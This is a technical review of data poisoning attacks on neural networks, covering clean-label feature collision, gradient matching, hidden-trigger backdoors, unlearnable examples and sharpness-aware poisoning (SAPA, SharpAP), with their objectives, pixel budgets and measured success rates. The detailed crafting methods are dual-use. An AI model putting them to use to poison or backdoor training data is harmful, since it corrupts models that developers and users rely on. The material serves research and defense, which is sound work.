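# Loss-landscape sharpness and the transfer of data poisons to retrained victim models

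## Data poisoning, surrogate models and sharpness

In a data poisoning attack, someone tampers with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Developers often scrape data from the web or take contributions from users, so an attacker can plant altered examples without access to the developer's computers. But the developer chooses the model's design, random starting point and training method, usually after the attacker has finished, so the poison has to work on a model the attacker has never seen. One line of research connects a poison's chance of working to the curvature of the loss, or how fast a model's error changes when its parameters shift slightly.

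A neural network computes its output from the input and its weights, the internal numbers written θ. A loss function measures how badly the outputs fit the correct labels. Training usually starts from random weights and moves them in many small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Two runs on the same data with different random starts generally end at different weights.

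### One altered image

An early experiment shows the basic trick. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked a classifier that tells dogs from fish. Suppose the attacker wants one particular fish photograph, the target t, to come out as "dog". The attacker takes an ordinary dog photograph b and searches for an image x that makes this sum small:

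‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's internal description of the image, the numbers it computes just before its final layer. The first term pulls the poison's description towards the fish's. The second, with a strength β that the attacker sets, keeps the pixels close to the dog. A person would correctly label the result "dog", which is why researchers call such attacks clean-label. Training then shifts the boundary between the classes until the poison lies on the dog side, and the fish next to it ends up on that side too.

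Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poison, and it worked every time. Accuracy on the test images fell by only 0.2% on average. However, the setup favored the attacker. The victim trained only the final layer, on top of a frozen network that the attacker also had, and that layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it was bound to fit the poison. When the team trained every layer of a smaller network, a single poison no longer moved the decision boundary. Training instead changed the early layers so that the network again represented the poison similarly to ordinary images of its class. Reaching success rates of up to 60% then required about 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in.

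### The attacker's problem on two levels

To poison a network that trains all its layers, the attacker has to anticipate the training itself. Two losses matter here. The training loss L is what the victim minimizes on its data. The attack loss Q is what the attacker wants to be low once training ends; in the example, Q is the loss of the label "dog" on the fish photograph. With δ for the changes to the poisoned images and D for the clean data, the task is:

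minimize Q(θ\*(δ)) over the allowed δ, where θ\*(δ) minimizes L(θ; D + δ) over θ

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same structure as an inner optimization, the training, inside an outer one, the attack. The notation varies between papers, but these two levels recur throughout the literature, including outside image classification. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies recommender systems, where the attacker registers fake users whose invented histories raise a chosen product in other people's recommendations. There L is the recommender's training loss, and Q is low when real users see the product.

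Solving the problem exactly would mean working out how each pixel affects the outcome of an entire training run. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) call this intractable for deep networks. *MetaPoison* (2020) introduced an approximation that computes the effect only a few training steps ahead, and used it to achieve the first successful clean-label poisoning of networks trained from random starting weights. Geiping and colleagues estimate that one attack took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data.

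The second difficulty is that the inner problem has many solutions, which more computing power does not change. The attacker computes the poison on one model, the surrogate, and someone else later trains another, the victim, on the poisoned data. This later step is called retraining, although the victim starts from random weights and may not have existed before. Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the victim. Geiping and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture (the layout of its layers) but not its starting weights or the order in which it sees the data. Other studies assume that the attacker does not know the architecture either.

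### Three families of attack

**Targeted gradient matching** aims at one or a few test images. The attacker shapes the poisons so that their training gradient points the same way as the gradient of Q. When the two gradients align, a small enough step that lowers L also lowers Q. Geiping and colleagues measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and maximize this cosine while holding the weights of one trained surrogate fixed. A perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel, for example to 8/255 of the brightness range. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images within that budget fooled freshly trained ResNet-18 networks 80% of the time.

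**Hidden-trigger backdoors** target a whole class of images. At test time the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small colorful patch, and the victim assigns the patched image to a class the attacker chose. None of the training images contain the patch. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) built such an attack on gradient matching, with Q as the average loss of the wrong label on patched images, and retrained the surrogate several times on the unfinished poisons. The attack altered 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, within a budget of 16/255. It succeeded on 85% of patched images when the victim shared the surrogate's architecture but not its starting weights. With 0.1% of the images altered, it succeeded on 25%.

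**Unlearnable examples** are designed to spoil the model altogether. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people post photographs that nobody could usefully train on. Their method adds noise that makes the training loss small, so the model learns the link between noise and label but little from the picture. Both levels of the optimization problem minimize this loss, and neither measures accuracy on clean images, which the method is meant to reduce. Adding noise of at most 8/255 to every CIFAR-10 training image lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from about 95% to about 20%.

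### Sharpness

Sharpness measures how much a loss can rise when the weights move a little. In the form that Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, made standard, it is:

S(θ) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of [L(θ + v) − L(θ)]

The vector v is a shift of the weights, ‖v‖ is its length, and ρ is the largest length allowed. The weight vectors within distance ρ of θ form its neighborhood, so sharpness is the highest loss in the neighborhood minus the loss at θ. For example, a model with a single weight and the loss ½θ² has its minimum at θ = 0, where the sharpness is 0.00125 if ρ = 0.05. With the steeper loss 50θ², the sharpness at the minimum is 0.125, a hundred times as much, although both losses are zero there.

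Researchers became interested in sharpness because of generalization, a model's ability to do well on new data. Networks that settle in flat regions tend to generalize better, though the link is empirical and sharpness has known weaknesses as a measure. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, point to two weaknesses that matter for poisoning.

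Sharpness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the sharpness without changing any output, because a shift of length 0.05 is a larger relative change to small weights than to large ones. A variant of the definition removes this effect by measuring each shift relative to the size of the weight.

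The other weakness is that L averages the loss over the full training set, so a model can look flat overall and still be sharp on part of the data. Poisons are often 1% of the data or less. If a shift in the weights raised the loss on a poisoned 1% by 2 and did not change the loss on the rest, L would rise by only 0.02.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret and colleagues turned the measure into a training method, sharpness-aware minimization or SAM. Ordinary training lowers L(θ). SAM tries to lower the worst value of L in the neighborhood of θ. Finding that worst point exactly is too hard, so SAM treats the loss as a straight slope over the short distance ρ, in which case the worst point lies directly uphill. Each update then has two steps:

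1. Compute the gradient ∇L at the current weights θ and move uphill by v = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖.
2. Compute the gradient again at θ + v, go back to θ, and take an ordinary downhill step from there with this second gradient.

For example, the loss L = 1.5θ₁² + 2θ₂² has gradient (3, 4) at θ = (1, 1). The gradient's length is 5, so with ρ = 0.05 SAM's uphill move is 0.05 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.03, 0.04). The first-order estimate of the rise in loss is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and the actual rise is about 0.255. At the shifted point (1.03, 1.04), the gradient is (3.09, 4.16). Using this gradient with a step size of 0.1, SAM moves from (1, 1) to (0.691, 0.584), while plain gradient descent would move to (0.7, 0.6). SAM's step is 3% larger in the first coordinate and 4% larger in the second, where the loss curves more strongly.

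The shortcut doesn't work at an exact minimum, where the gradient is zero and the uphill direction is undefined, even if the loss rises steeply nearby. In practice, SAM computes its gradients on small random batches of data, where they are rarely zero. Tan and colleagues note that computing the uphill move on the full dataset works substantially worse. Each SAM update also needs two gradient computations instead of one. To compensate, Foret and colleagues trained the runs without SAM for twice as long, and SAM still cut the test error of a large CIFAR-10 classifier from 2.2% to 1.6%. They recommend ρ = 0.05 as a default.

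### Weight decay

Weight decay is an older and simpler way of restraining a model: at each training step, it shrinks every weight by a small fraction. With step size α and decay rate λ, the update is:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇L(θ)

For plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, (λ/2α)‖θ‖², to the training loss, as *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proves. The two are not equivalent for Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient by its past size. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under true decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) lists gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, as another exception. Two victim models trained with the same nominal "weight decay" may therefore have been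 regularized differently.

Weight decay and SAM can be used together, and the SAM objective of Foret and colleagues includes a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. But weight decay changes the scale of the weights, and the plain definition of sharpness depends on that scale. If two victims are trained with different weight decay, lower sharpness in one may partly reflect the difference in the size of their weights.

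### Three surfaces with one name

A loss landscape is a surface whose height is the loss and whose horizontal position represents whatever can vary. In work on data poisoning, the term can refer to any of three surfaces.

The first is the training loss L over the weights. SAM and weight decay act on this one.

The second is the attack loss Q over the same weights. Retraining moves the victim to a new position, and the attack works if Q is low there. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) apply SAM's uphill step to Q and state that its sharpness is distinct from that of the ordinary training loss. To see how much the two can differ, let the training loss L be the shallow bowl from earlier and Q the steep one. A victim that stops 0.05 away from the surrogate has a training loss only 0.00125 higher, too little to notice, while the attack loss has risen a hundred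 times as much. If L were the steep bowl and Q the shallow one, the same move would raise the training loss considerably but barely weaken the poison.

On the third surface, the weights are fixed and the pixels of a training image vary. To match the attacker's gradient while staying within a small pixel budget, the attacker needs a point where small pixel changes shift the image's gradient a lot. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, plotted the training loss around such images and found that effective poisons create small, sharp regions of high loss. Slight changes to the pixels can then ruin the match, so their defense adds noise to the training images. This result doesn't show what happens when the poison stays the same and the victim's weights differ.

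The loss surfaces over weights and over inputs are related, but not by any simple rule. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares SAM, which trains against shifts in the weights, with adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to raise its loss. In one comparison, SAM alone raised accuracy on maliciously altered test images from 3.4% to 25.4%, so it also gave some protection against shifts in the input. Adversarial training reached more than 50%. However, *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) shows that, for a simple linear classifier, training against altered inputs makes the loss sharper over the weights.

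## How a poison comes to depend on the model it was made on

In a deep network, the victim's trained weights depend on the random initialization as well as the poisoned data, although the notation θ\*(δ) shows only the dependence on the data. For some simple models, the poisoned data alone determines the weights.

### One solution or many

A model with two weights shows the difference. Let its output be θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and let the only training example be the input (1, 1) with the correct output 1. Any two weights that add to 1 fit this example perfectly, so the solutions form a line. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent moves the weights only along the direction (1, 1) and stops at the point on the line nearest its start. A run from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and a run from (2, 0) ends at (1.5, −0.5).

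Suppose an attacker wants a higher output on the test input (1, −1) and changes the training input to (1.5, 0.5). A training run from (0, 0) now ends at (0.6, 0.2), and the test output rises from 0 to 0.4. A run from (2, 0) ends at (0.8, −0.4), and the test output falls from 2 to 1.2. An attacker whose surrogate started at (0, 0) would think the poison worked, but it would lower the test output of a victim that started at (2, 0).

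Ridge regression avoids this by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. The loss then has curvature of at least λ in every direction (strong convexity), so it has exactly one minimum. With λ = 0.5 and a loss of half the squared error, the same poison raises the test output from 0 to 1/3 wherever training starts. Convexity alone doesn't guarantee a single minimum, since the loss without the penalty is also convex but has a line of minima.

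Early poisoning attacks worked on linear and convex models but were weak on deep networks. He et al. link this difference to the loss having a single minimum in the simpler models but not in deep networks, which usually have more weights than training examples and whose losses are not convex.

When the inner problem has several solutions, the attacker's problem is incomplete until it specifies which one counts. Theorists have long chosen either the solution with the lowest Q (the optimistic convention) or the one with the highest (the pessimistic convention). Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, show that common algorithms follow neither convention. The solution these algorithms find depends on how they train the inner model. A cold-start algorithm returns to the same initial weights after every change to the data, while a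 warm-start algorithm continues from the current weights. The two are equivalent if the inner problem is strongly convex and each training run converges.

In deep or otherwise underdetermined models they can differ greatly. Vicol and colleagues tested this on dataset distillation, which condenses a large dataset into a few synthetic examples. Distillation has the same two levels as poisoning, with the loss on the original data in place of Q. They used a linear classifier to condense 10,000 handwritten digits into one synthetic image. The classifier trained alongside the changing image reached 90.8% accuracy on the original digits. A new classifier trained from scratch on the finished image reached 12.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The first classifier had trained on every intermediate version of the image, and its weights retained information that the final version lacked.

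This applies to poisoning only by analogy. The method behind unlearnable examples also alternates between training a model and changing the data, yet its noise still ruins networks trained from scratch. This is perhaps because noise on every training image creates a shortcut that networks can learn from almost any initialization. But even a cold start covers only one initialization, and the victim will use a different one.

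### What gradient matching takes for granted

Gradient matching freezes its surrogate's weights at a value θ₀ while it aligns the poisons' training gradient with the gradient of Q. Geiping and colleagues use a surrogate trained on clean data, which the attacker can either train or download. They pick training images that already carry the wrong label, add random changes within the budget, and adjust the pixels 250 times to raise the cosine between the two gradients. They do this from eight random starts and keep the poisons with the highest cosine.

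Every cosine in this procedure is computed at θ₀. A victim that trains on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128 images starts from random weights very different from θ₀ and makes about 78,000 updates.

For the poison to work there, the alignment has to hold along the victim's path. Let c be the cosine between ∇Q and the full training gradient ∇L at the victim's current weights, and let ℓ be an upper limit on how strongly Q curves. A standard bound for one step of size α is:

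Q(θ − α∇L) ≤ Q(θ) − αc‖∇Q‖‖∇L‖ + ½α²ℓ‖∇L‖²

Q is certain to fall if αℓ < 2c‖∇Q‖/‖∇L‖. For example, if the two gradients have equal length, the cosine c is 0.2 and the step size α is 0.1, Q is certain to fall when its curvature ℓ stays below 4. If c is negative, the condition cannot be met, and a small enough step makes Q rise.

Two things can spoil the match. First, ∇L includes the clean images, often 99% of the data, whose gradients may push the target back towards its correct label. Second, both gradients change direction as the weights change. After a small shift v, the gradient of Q is roughly ∇Q(θ₀) + Hv, where the matrix H describes the curvature of Q. Where Q curves strongly, its gradient changes direction quickly, and a match made at θ₀ may not last unless the poisons' gradient changes with it. An attacker with an unlimited pixel budget could ensure this by making the poison a copy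 of the target, so that the two gradients agree at any weights, but a small budget rules this out.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough and c stays above some fixed positive number from some point in training onwards, the gradient of Q shrinks to zero. Q then stops changing, though not necessarily at a low value. They call lasting alignment their strongest assumption, and they checked it by tracking the cosine while a ResNet-18 trained. The cosine became negative after the first phase of training on clean data but stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, so in this case a match made at one set of weights carried over to others.

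Another of their experiments suggests that data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that most developers apply to training images, can hinder transfer more than new random weights do. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a perturbation budget of 16/255, poisons from a single surrogate fooled every freshly trained victim, across ten targets with eight victims each, when neither the surrogate nor the victims used augmentation. Success fell to 32.5% when the victims used it, and recovered to 91.25% when it was also used during crafting. The first set of poisons had overfitted more to the surrogate's unaugmented images than to its weights.

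### How much poisons lose

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) ran the broadest test in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* They first reproduced four older attacks in settings close to the original papers. Then they gave every attacker the same ResNet-18 surrogate, let each one alter 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by at most 8/255 per pixel, and trained new networks from scratch. The success rates below are percentages, each from 100 trials.

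| Attack | Close to original setting | New ResNet-18 | New MobileNetV2 | New VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (the dog-and-fish attack) | 92 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Convex polytope (poisons surround the target) | 88 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean-label backdoor (visible patch) | 86 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Early hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient matching | not reproduced | 45 | 25 | 8 |

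Retraining doesn't account for the whole collapse, because several things changed at once. The original tests of the clean-label backdoor already used networks trained from scratch. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept that attack's original setting and only tightened the pixel budget to 8/255, its success rate fell from 86% to 10%. Feature collision, which originally had no hard pixel limit, fell from 92% to 7% under the same change.

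Their transfer-learning test, in which the victim trains only a final layer on top of a frozen network, gives a cleaner comparison. An attack called Bullseye Polytope, which centers the poisons around the target in the network's internal representation, succeeded 85% of the time when the victim used the attacker's own network. On two other networks, it averaged 8.5%. The poisons, budget and training procedure were the same, so the drop comes from the change of network, although the test can't separate the effect of new weights from that of a new architecture. One exception to the generally poor results was on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where the same attack succeeded in 44% of 25 trials against VGG16 networks trained from scratch.

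Longer training seems to weaken gradient matching further. Geiping and colleagues reported 90% success against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and a budget of 16/255. With the same dataset, architecture and budget, He and colleagues measured 72.9%. They attribute the difference to training their victims for 160 epochs instead of 40, and they also found lower success at 160 when they compared the two lengths themselves. They don't explain the decline, and they tested too few lengths to tell whether it levels off.

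Whether a poison works depends partly on chance, even when the training recipe stays the same. *MetaPoison* crafted six sets of 500 poisons against one photograph of a bird, each with a different random seed, and trained 300 victims on each set. The six sets performed almost identically, but within each set only roughly half the victims misclassified the bird. In a related experiment with 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack loss on the bird reached the boundary between success and failure, then fluctuated around it from step to step for the rest of training. For a poison of this strength, the outcome may depend on when the victim's training stops.

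Backdoors that don't rely on a surrogate avoid most of these problems. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, stamped a white square on 5–20% of the training images and changed their labels. The attack's success rate ranged from 96.7% to 100% on three very different kinds of classifier, including random forests, which have no gradients to match. But anyone inspecting the data could spot the poisoned images.

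### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates hide large differences between targets, which *MetaPoison* had already reported among images of the same class. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences more systematically. It ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images towards each of the nine wrong classes, with eight freshly trained victims for each of the 900 attacks. Mean success was 78.9%, but few attacks were close to the mean. All eight victims gave the wrong label in 58.7% of attacks, while at most three did in 17.4%.

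Much of this variation can be predicted without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often the networks labeled each test image correctly across all epochs and random starts. Attacks on images that the networks often got wrong had an average success rate of 93.8%. For images that the networks classified reliably, the average was as low as 47.3% in some classes. A second predictor is the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model assign the wrong label. Targets that need a longer step tend to be harder to poison.

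These results may partly explain the half-successful poisons above. If clean networks already classify an image differently from one another, a weak poison may be enough from nearly any initialization, whereas if they classify it the same way, the poison has to overcome that shared classification in each new victim. The attacker in these experiments knows the victim's architecture and training scheme, so it remains unknown whether poisons aimed at hard targets also lose more of their effectiveness when the architecture changes.

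### Averaging over many surrogates

The older remedy for overfitting to one surrogate is to use several. With K architectures and R random starts of each, the attacker minimizes the average attack loss:

(1/KR) Σₖ Σᵣ Q(θₖᵣ(δ))

Here θₖᵣ(δ) is the weights of architecture k, started from r, after full training or a few training steps on the poisoned data. Gradient matching can average its cosines in the same way. The hope is that a poison that works on many sampled models will also work on an unseen one, just as a classifier trained on many photographs can recognize a new photograph.

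*MetaPoison* also varies how far each surrogate has trained by starting its 24 surrogates at different epochs. Each time it updates the poisons, the algorithm copies each surrogate, trains the copy for two steps on data that includes the poisons, and measures the attack loss. It averages the 24 losses, changes the poisons' pixels to lower the average, and then trains each surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. When a surrogate reaches the final epoch, the algorithm resets it to new random weights.

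Poisons made with this method on a single surrogate were ineffective, and success increased with the number of surrogates until it leveled off at around 24. The benefit of re-initializing the surrogates is less certain. Poisons succeeded in 60% of victim runs with re-initialization and 51% when the surrogates kept their original starting weights, but if each figure comes from 100 runs, the nine-point gap has a standard error of about seven points. Gradient matching can work with one surrogate, as its augmentation experiment showed, so the need for an ensemble depends partly on the attack.

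Variety in architecture can matter more than the number of surrogates. Geiping and colleagues tested their attack with several surrogate ensembles on the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues. Going from one ResNet-18 surrogate to four raised success on new ResNet-18 victims from 45% to 55%, but success on VGG11 went from 8% to 7%. With six surrogates, two each of ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, success was 35% on VGG11 and 49% on ResNet-18. However, the ensemble included VGG11, so this doesn't show that the poisons would work on an architecture outside the ensemble.

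Crafting a poison on several models can make it less effective on the attacker's own networks, since the same pixels have to work against several networks at once. In the transfer-learning test with 250 poisons, using an ensemble raised feature collision's success rate from 17% to 69% on unfamiliar networks but lowered it from 93% to 79% on the attacker's own.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each surrogate needs its own training run, and every update of the pixels needs a gradient from each surrogate, so both the training and the crafting grow with the product KR. Three architectures with eight starts each make 24 surrogates. Of the estimated 8,893 epochs for one *MetaPoison* attack, 8,640 come from 60 poison updates on 24 surrogates, with six epochs' worth of work per surrogate for each update. Geiping and colleagues calculated that the same method would need more than 500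 GPU-days for an ImageNet attack, compared with less than four GPU-hours for gradient matching on one surrogate, so they used no ensembles on ImageNet. In timings by He and colleagues, a targeted attack took about ten times longer to craft with eight surrogate architectures than with one.

A low average attack loss can also hide a surrogate on which the poison fails. If a poison has a loss of 0.1 on 23 surrogates and 5 on the last, the average is about 0.3, but the last surrogate almost certainly doesn't give the target the attacker's chosen label. A second poison with a loss of 0.3 on all 24 has about the same average and fools them all. An attacker who minimizes only the average has no reason to prefer the second poison, even though it works on more surrogates.

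## Optimizing a poison against the worst nearby model

An attacker can avoid this problem by minimizing the highest attack loss among the surrogates instead of the average. But the attacker still has to train every surrogate, and the attack may do worse on the victim than on any of them. SAPA, the sharpness-aware attack by He and colleagues, starts by considering all the models the victim could become, then narrows the search to models near a single surrogate.

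### From all fitting models to a ball

Whatever training method the victim uses, it should at least reach a low loss on its training data. He and colleagues collect every model that does so on the poisoned data:

Θ(δ) = {θ : L(θ; D + δ) ≤ τ}

The threshold τ is the highest training loss that still counts as a good fit. The set includes models with different random starts, training methods and architectures. For the attacker, the worst of them is the one with the highest attack loss, so the ideal poison solves this problem:

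minimize over δ: max over θ in Θ(δ) of Q(θ)

If the maximum is low, the poison works on every model that fits the data, and it doesn't matter which one the victim becomes.

He and colleagues replace this problem because it is hard to solve. For large networks, it may also have no useful solution. Suppose the attacker wants a fish photograph to be classified as "dog", and the victim's network is large enough to fit the poisoned data plus that photograph with its correct label. A model that fits both belongs to Θ(δ), and the attack fails on it. Large networks can memorize far more than one extra image, so such a model exists for almost any poison with a small pixel budget. The maximum includes this model even though ordinary training might never find it.

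SAPA therefore looks only at models close to one that training did find. It takes a surrogate with weights θ\*(δ), trained on the poisoned data, and considers shifts v of length at most ρ:

minimize over δ: max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of Q(θ\*(δ) + v), where θ\*(δ) minimizes L(θ; D + δ) over θ

Optimizing against the worst nearby model adds a third level to the attacker's problem. The attacker trains the surrogate at the innermost level, searches for the worst model in a ball around it at the middle level, and adjusts the poison at the outer level. He et al. set the ball's radius, ρ, to 0.05 in all their experiments.

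The ball may contain models that are not in Θ(δ). He et al. reason that a slightly shifted model probably still fits the data, but this depends on the training loss. If τ is 0.01, a model shifted by 0.05 from the minimum stays in Θ(δ) when L is the shallow bowl from earlier, but not when it is the steep one. SAPA doesn't check whether shifted models stay in the set. Θ(δ) also contains models far outside the ball, including all those with other architectures, which no shift of the surrogate's weights can reach. He et al. acknowledge that they search only within the surrogate's architecture, although they found that the poisons also became more effective against other architectures.

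### Two poisons and one weight

In a targeted attack, Q is the same function of the weights for every poison. The poison changes which weights training ends at. A robust poison leads training to weights where Q is low and stays low nearby.

Suppose a model has a single weight, and v is the difference between the victim's weight and that of a surrogate trained on the same poison. Near the surrogate's weight, Q = 0.10 + 200v² for poison A and Q = 0.30 + 10v² for poison B. The attack succeeds if Q is below 0.69, which in a two-class classifier means that the attacker's label has a probability of more than half.

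| Shift v | Q with poison A | Q with poison B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 0.40 |

An attacker who evaluates Q only at the surrogate chooses A. An attacker who compares worst cases with ρ = 0.05 chooses B, because its worst case is 0.325 and A's is 0.60. If the victim ends up at v = 0.1, only B works.

However, that victim lies outside the ball, so the minimization didn't guarantee that B would work on it. B works at 0.1 because its attack loss keeps rising slowly beyond 0.05. A poison whose attack loss was equally flat inside the ball but rose steeply just outside it would have had the same score. Both poisons work inside the ball, because A fails only at shifts above about 0.054 and B only above about 0.197.

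The choice also depends on the radius, since A has the lower maximum for any ρ below about 0.032. Choosing by the worst case can also result in a higher average attack loss. If victims were spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, their average attack loss would be about 0.27 with A and 0.31 with B.

This qualifies an argument that Xie and colleagues make for their recommender attack, SharpAP, which uses the same idea. They point out that the average attack loss over a set of victims can't exceed the maximum, so lowering the maximum lowers an upper bound on the average. That's correct, but the average itself may not fall, as A and B show. The bound also applies only to victims in the set over which the attacker took the maximum, so once the ball replaces the set of all fitting models, the bound doesn't limit the attack loss of victims outside the ball.

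### One step uphill

To find the worst shift, SAPA borrows SAM's straight-slope approximation and applies it to Q instead of L:

Q(θ\* + v) ≈ Q(θ\*) + v·∇Q(θ\*)

The product v·∇Q is largest when v points in the same direction as the gradient and is as long as the ball allows. The worst shift is then approximately:

v̂ = ρ∇Q(θ\*)/‖∇Q(θ\*)‖

At this shift, the estimated attack loss is Q(θ\*) + ρ‖∇Q(θ\*)‖.

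The formulas in both attack papers, Xie et al. and He et al., differ from this one. They follow the derivation of Foret et al. but multiply by the length of the gradient instead of dividing by it. With Euclidean distance, their formula becomes v̂ = ρ‖∇Q‖∇Q, which has length ρ‖∇Q‖². With ρ = 0.05 and a gradient of length 5, the shift would have length 1.25, which is 25 times the radius. With a gradient of length 0.1, it would have length 0.0005, a hundredth of the radius. The two versions agree only if the gradient has length 1.

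These are probably misprints. Foret and colleagues explain that, for ordinary distance, the step rescales the gradient to length ρ. Xie and colleagues use the estimate Q(θ\*) + ρ‖∇Q(θ\*)‖, which follows only from the normalized step. The general formula in Xie and colleagues' paper also has an exponent of q where Foret and colleagues have q − 1, but the simplified version in the same paper doesn't repeat this discrepancy. We can't tell from the formulas alone which version either team used in its experiments.

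SAPA uses the straight-line approximation only to choose the shift. It then computes the gradient of Q at the shifted weights, so the curvature between the two points affects the result. The one-weight example can show this if each surrogate stops 0.01 to the right of its minimum, because at v = 0 both slopes are zero and there is no uphill direction. The slopes are then 4 for A and 0.2 for B, and the straight-line estimates of the worst case are close together, at 0.32 and 0.311. But the step of 0.05 takes each model to 0.06 from its minimum, where the actual losses are 0.82 and 0.336. In a real attack the slope is rarely zero, since the surrogate's training minimizes L rather than Q.

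With more than one weight, the step can go in the wrong direction. Suppose a shift (v₁, v₂) raises Q by 0.1v₁ + 100v₂². At the surrogate, the gradient points along v₁, so a step of length 0.05 raises Q by only 0.005. A shift of the same length along v₂ would raise Q by 0.25, fifty times as much. A poison can therefore do well against the one-step estimate and still fail on a model inside the ball.

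The method also treats v̂ as fixed, although its direction depends on the gradient at θ\* and so changes with the weights. An exact calculation would include extra terms for this change, which Foret and colleagues dropped from SAM to save time. In a first experiment, keeping the terms unexpectedly made SAM's results worse. Both attacks drop them too, but that experiment concerned ordinary training, so we can't infer from it whether the omission helps or hurts a poison.

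### What changes in gradient matching

In a targeted attack, SAPA changes one ingredient of gradient matching. The attacker still adjusts the pixels to align two gradients, but computes the attack gradient at the shifted weights:

minimize over δ: 1 − cos(∇Q(θ₀ + v̂), ∇L(θ₀; D + δ))

The training gradient stays at θ₀, the weights of the frozen surrogate. Since the cosine ignores length, the shift makes a difference only if it turns the attack gradient. For a small ρ, the shifted gradient is approximately:

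∇Q(θ₀ + v̂) ≈ ∇Q(θ₀) + ρH∇Q(θ₀)/‖∇Q(θ₀)‖

H again describes the curvature of Q. The right-hand side is also the gradient of Q + ρ‖∇Q‖. A poison that matches this gradient pushes training towards weights where the attack loss is low and its slope is gentle.

How far the gradient turns depends on how unevenly Q curves. Suppose ∇Q is (1, 1), and Q has a curvature of 100 along the second weight and none along the first. With ρ = 0.05, the shift is about 0.035 in each coordinate, and the gradient becomes roughly (1, 4.5). The poison now has to act mainly on the second weight, where a small error would hurt the attack most. In the earlier SAM example, where the curvature was gentler, the gradient went from (3, 4) to (3.09, 4.16), turning less than a third of a degree. If Q had that shape, SAPA would produce almost the same poison as ordinary gradient matching.

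SAPA's stated objective centers the ball on a model trained on the poison, so the ball moves whenever the poison changes. The targeted algorithm instead computes the shifted gradient once, at a model trained on clean data, and keeps that gradient fixed while it adjusts the pixels. It therefore never searches for the worst model near one on which the poison has worked. A clean model usually gives the target its correct label, so Q is already high there, and the shift leads to a model that is even less likely to give the target the attacker's label.

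The targeted version of SAPA needs only one extra gradient of Q for the entire attack, so it adds very little computation. But it doesn't minimize the maximum of Q over any ball. Like ordinary gradient matching, it relies on the alignment lasting while the victim trains. It differs in the direction it aligns with, which takes some account of how Q curves around the clean model.

The hidden-trigger version comes closer to the objective. Since Q is an average over many patched images, the attacker looks for one shift of the weights that weakens the backdoor across all of them. The algorithm also updates the surrogate on the poisoned data while crafting, as *Sleeper Agent* does, so the ball doesn't stay centered on a clean model. But the attack still matches gradients rather than directly lowering the worst-case loss.

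### What changes in unlearnable examples

Unlearnable examples don't use gradient matching. He and colleagues instead insert a shift of the weights between the two alternating stages of the original method, training the model and changing the noise. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Train the surrogate for a set number of steps on the noisy images.
2. Hold the noise fixed and find the shift v̂ that most increases the loss on these noisy images.
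3. Hold the shifted weights fixed and adjust the noise to lower the loss there.

The noise then has to remain a good clue to the label even for a model whose weights differ slightly from the surrogate's.

Step 2 raises the training loss L, not the attack loss Q. The attacker wants the victim to do badly on clean images, so a natural choice for Q is the negative of the loss on clean images. The worst nearby model for the attacker would then be the one that classifies clean images best. Step 2 instead finds a model that has partly lost the link between noise and label. A model that guesses at random on both noisy and clean images has a high training loss, but it also does badly on clean images, as the attacker wants.

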